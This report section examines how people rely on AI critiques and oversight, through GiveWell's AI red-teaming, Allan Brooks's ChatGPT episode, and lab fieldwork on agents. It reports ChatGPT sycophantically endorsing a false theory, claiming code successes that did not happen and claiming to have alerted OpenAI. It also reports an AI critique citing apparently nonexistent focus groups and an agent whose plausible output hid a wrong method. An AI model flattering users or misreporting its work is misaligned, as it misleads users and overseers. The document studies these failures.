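Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, would rather use AI to improve human reviewers. Conferences receive so many submissions that they have had to recruit many inexperienced reviewers. NeurIPS alone received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. In the proposed training, learners would identify good and bad reviews, repair drafts with planted flaws, and finally review a whole paper, with an AI system commenting on their work. A similar system would later suggest changes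 to their real reviews.

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that junior reviewers might accept these suggestions uncritically and gradually lose the ability to judge papers themselves. They would make every suggestion optional to reduce this risk, but a junior reviewer must still recognise a bad suggestion to decline it. The training might help with that, but Yun and colleagues have not yet tested it.

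## Case reports of people who relied on AI criticism

People who ask an AI system to criticise their work need to recognise its bad suggestions. Case reports describe what happened when people could judge the feedback and when they could not. These reports can show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often, because people mostly write about unusual cases.

### How GiveWell used AI to criticise its research

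GiveWell, a charity evaluator, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to health programmes in poorer countries, based on estimates of how much good each dollar does. Its staff regularly look for weaknesses in these estimates but don't have time to do this thoroughly for every programme. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes tests between May and September 2025 in which AI systems did part of this work.

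In the first stage, ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature on a programme and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages. In the second, an AI reviewer received this summary along with GiveWell's report and some internal documents. Its instructions were to think of 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already covered each one, and keep the 15 that were most original and would matter most. Staff then read the list and chose the critiques worth pursuing.

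| Programme | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | 4 | 1 | Floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine |
| Treatment of malnutrition | 2 | 1 | Some children would have gained weight anyway |
| Syphilis screening | 3 | 2 | Where syphilis is rare, tests may lead to needless treatment |
| Malaria vaccines | 2 | 1 | Local parasites may differ from the vaccine's target |
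| Seasonal malaria medicine | 3 | 0 | Carers may not give the second and third doses |
| Bed nets | 3 | 1 | Better housing may explain part of the fall in malaria |

GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the critiques were useful, meaning worth investigating but not necessarily correct. The rest either misunderstood its work or were unlikely to affect its conclusions. By December 2025, staff had the impression that the useful share had risen to about 30%, but they had not systematically repeated the test. GiveWell doesn't expect the critiques to lead to major changes in its grants.

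GiveWell staff had already thought of 11 of the 17 critiques in the table but had not included them in the documents they gave the AI reviewer. GiveWell takes this as a sign that AI can catch real problems. The 11 critiques worked much like planted errors, but GiveWell doesn't say how many other known concerns the reviewer missed, so readers can't calculate its recall.

### What the staff's knowledge contributed

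The AI was no help in filtering its own critiques. GiveWell staff spent about an hour on each list, or roughly four minutes per critique if the list had 15. They could work this fast because they knew what their own estimates contained. For example, some critiques were about data that GiveWell doesn't use, which an outsider would have had to search through a large spreadsheet to discover.

One AI critique raised the concern that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, citing focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. GiveWell's staff rejected the evidence but kept the concern because they found it plausible. A non-expert could have mistakenly trusted the critique because it cited a source, or mistakenly dismissed it once the source seemed to be invented.

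The malnutrition critique was that clinics weigh children on admission, when they are at their thinnest, and again at discharge. Weight fluctuates, so some children would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that its estimate was probably too high for this reason, but its staff also knew that the estimate left out other benefits of the programme, such as antibiotics and medical referrals, which would raise it. Someone who had only the critique would have lowered the estimate without accounting for those benefits.

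The AI was most useful on subjects that GiveWell had studied less. For syphilis, it found studies that staff hadn't read, although their own later search turned up more that the AI had missed. For bed nets, one of GiveWell's most thoroughly researched programmes, it rarely raised anything new. The staff working on syphilis lacked only some of the literature. They already knew how to assess a medical study and how their own estimates worked, so the case doesn't show that AI criticism helps people most when they know least.

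In the discussion of GiveWell's forum post about the tests, a reader asked whether staff would have learned more by spending the same time reading the literature themselves. GiveWell replied that it had not rigorously compared the two, but thought AI criticism was currently worthwhile for syphilis and not for bed nets. The reader also complained that the critiques lacked sources. GiveWell said that demanding many citations at the start had made the critiques worse, so staff asked for sources only when a critique seemed credible.

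GiveWell considered using several specialised agents but suspected the gains would be marginal. An outsider disagreed in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, blaming the weak results on the single-pass procedure and describing a six-stage system of agents built from GiveWell's public materials. Those materials don't include everything the staff have considered, so only GiveWell could say which of the system's critiques were new.

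### A theory that ChatGPT kept endorsing

In 2025 several people without scientific training came to believe they had made an important discovery with the help of a chatbot that both developed the idea and assessed it. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, gave the New York Times his entire conversation with ChatGPT, more than 3,000 pages long. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's report.

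In May 2025 Brooks watched a video about pi with his son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He suggested that mathematics might need to account for time. ChatGPT called the idea revolutionary and helped him turn it into a theory in which numbers change. Brooks was sceptical and pointed out that he hadn't finished high school. Over three weeks he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

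Brooks also wanted proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs that were supposed to break encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened. Brooks had no training in programming and couldn't tell that these reports were false. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the material at the newspaper's request and was not persuaded. He noticed that it blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings, which is a warning sign to a mathematician. He also thought that long, neatly structured replies make such work look rigorous.

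If a chatbot endorses the user's theory whether or not the theory is correct, 50 endorsements don't change the odds that it is correct. They would be strong evidence if they were independent and each was more likely for a correct theory than for a wrong one.

ChatGPT's replies to Brooks seem to have been close to this second case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, used the company's safety tools to analyse more than 200 messages from one of the conversations. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of those messages and praised him as unique in 91%.

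Brooks looked for human experts by writing to government agencies and security researchers, but almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people similarly took a failure to find contradictions as support for GPT-4's answers.

### What ended the belief

Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot Gemini. According to Milton, his first question was leading, and Gemini replied that if the theory was viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. Some days later he started a new chat and asked, as a neutral hypothetical, how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini said the chance that it was real was close to zero. For half an hour he passed each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was not real.

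A further test by the New York Times suggests that the fresh start mattered more than the change of model. Its reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. But the test covered only one conversation, and nobody seems to have put the neutral question to ChatGPT in a session without memory of the earlier chats. Even a new session was not necessarily a fresh start, because ChatGPT could at the time draw on a user's previous conversations.

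In its final answer, Gemini judged how likely the supposed achievement was from Brooks's description, without reviewing the mathematics. The answer helped him but didn't show him where the theory went wrong. ChatGPT's retraction was also unreliable, because in it ChatGPT claimed to have reported the matter to OpenAI staff, which it had no means of doing.

Others discovered their mistakes in different ways. Joe Alary, also from the Toronto area, thought he was working towards a unified theory of physics and hired programmers to build software around his work. They found only fragments of pseudo-code, because he had been saving over the same file every day. A man from New York State who gives his name as James had come to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He says in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he recognised his own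 experience when he read about Brooks.

Physicists have also worked with chatbots on new results. Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andy Strominger and his collaborators gave an OpenAI model a problem that had stumped them about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. The model solved it after 12 hours, and they turned the result into a paper. In *Vibe physics*, a guest article for Anthropic, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude through 110 drafts of a physics paper and calls the model "eager to please". Both accounts come from people or institutions with an interest in the success, but these physicists had the training to check the work.

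### Advice for people who can't check the work

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, by the LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025), is a guide for people in Brooks's position. The first step is to give a written summary of the idea to a different leading model, ideally from a new account and at least with memory switched off. The guide advises them not to present the idea as their own, because models tend to validate users' work, and to decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. If the answer is critical, it advises against taking it back to the first chatbot, which may persuade them to dismiss the criticism.

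The second step is to state a prediction that could turn out false, record it publicly and run the experiment. The user should write a short account and ask experts for feedback only after running the experiment.

A favourable answer to the first step isn't enough. Suppose that five of 1,000 claimed breakthroughs are real, and that a fresh model endorses 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others. It endorses four real breakthroughs and about 100 mistaken ones, so an endorsed claim still has only about a 4% chance of being real. A rejected claim has about a 0.1% chance.

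The first step relies mainly on an overall verdict, although a critique usually gives an overseer more to examine. In the discussion of eggsyntax's post, a reader argued that people should engage with the model's specific objections instead. The author replied that people misled by a chatbot have usually had plenty of feedback on details but lack an assessment of the whole. Without a prior commitment, they can also easily dismiss an answer they don't like.

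The choice of model also matters. After trying the prompt on more cases, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini, the chatbot that had helped Brooks, because it became sycophantic too easily.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, objected that the second step sets an unrealistic standard, since much good science involves no experiment or testable hypothesis. The author largely agreed but feared that people would use any stated exception to excuse their own theories. A third reader, who had been working on a theory with AI help, recognised their project in the list of warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". Experts didn't reply to them either, so they decided to prepare a paper for peer review. They warned that such advice may discourage people with sensible ideas. It is unclear from their account whether their idea was sound.

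### Why there is no reliable count

Brooks helped found a support group called the Human Line, which had about 200 members in early 2026. Some members are relatives of the people affected, and many of the experiences involve relationships with chatbots, not discoveries. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about 560,000, may be showing signs of mania or psychosis. NPR, which produced the Michigan Public story, could not verify this estimate. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people hold a mistaken belief about their work.

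News coverage is no more reliable for counting these cases. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists articles with the same headline from two newspapers, so counting articles could count one case twice. People who checked an idea early and dropped it rarely make the news, and people who still believe in a false discovery don't describe themselves as mistaken.

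Brooks's case may also be unusual. He was sleeping and eating little, and he was using GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI says it made the next model less sycophantic. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The case can't show how much each circumstance contributed.

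### Supervising agents in a laboratory

People who supervise AI agents at work usually have more training and support than Brooks did, but they can still miss a fault if they see only the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

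In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its results fell within the accepted range, and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. When they examined its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. If five flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres a second, for instance, the third fly's speed equals the group average of 10. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

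He also described how an agent can attach every label to the wrong video frame when it moves data between two programming languages, because indexing starts at 0 in one language and at 1 in the other. The code runs and the graph still looks plausible. A reviewer has to know the method to suspect either fault.

Even reading the record of an agent's work can be impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log came to 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading.

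Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to understand the system, see what it does, control it, and have the chance to intervene in time. They say developers tend to provide pause and approve buttons but neglect the first two needs. The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

The fieldwork supports the claim that correct-looking output can hide a faulty method. It is weaker evidence about how overseers behave in ordinary jobs, because these scientists were testing agents and deliberately looking for faults. Passi and Singh describe selected episodes and don't count how often the scientists missed something.

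Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise, and treat it as part of their job. Organisations should specify who can stop an agent, demand a rerun or challenge a result before anyone relies on it, and what expertise a person needs to judge whether the method was acceptable. For novices, Passi and Singh suggest simplified summaries and automatic alerts, but a summary of the fruit fly task could easily have left out the one detail that mattered.

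An employer can give reviewers time and authority more easily than expertise. The engineers in LeadDev's survey often lacked context for the changes they reviewed, and more time could partly fix that. Brooks spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT and could have stopped at any time, but he had no way to tell whether the mathematics was sound.
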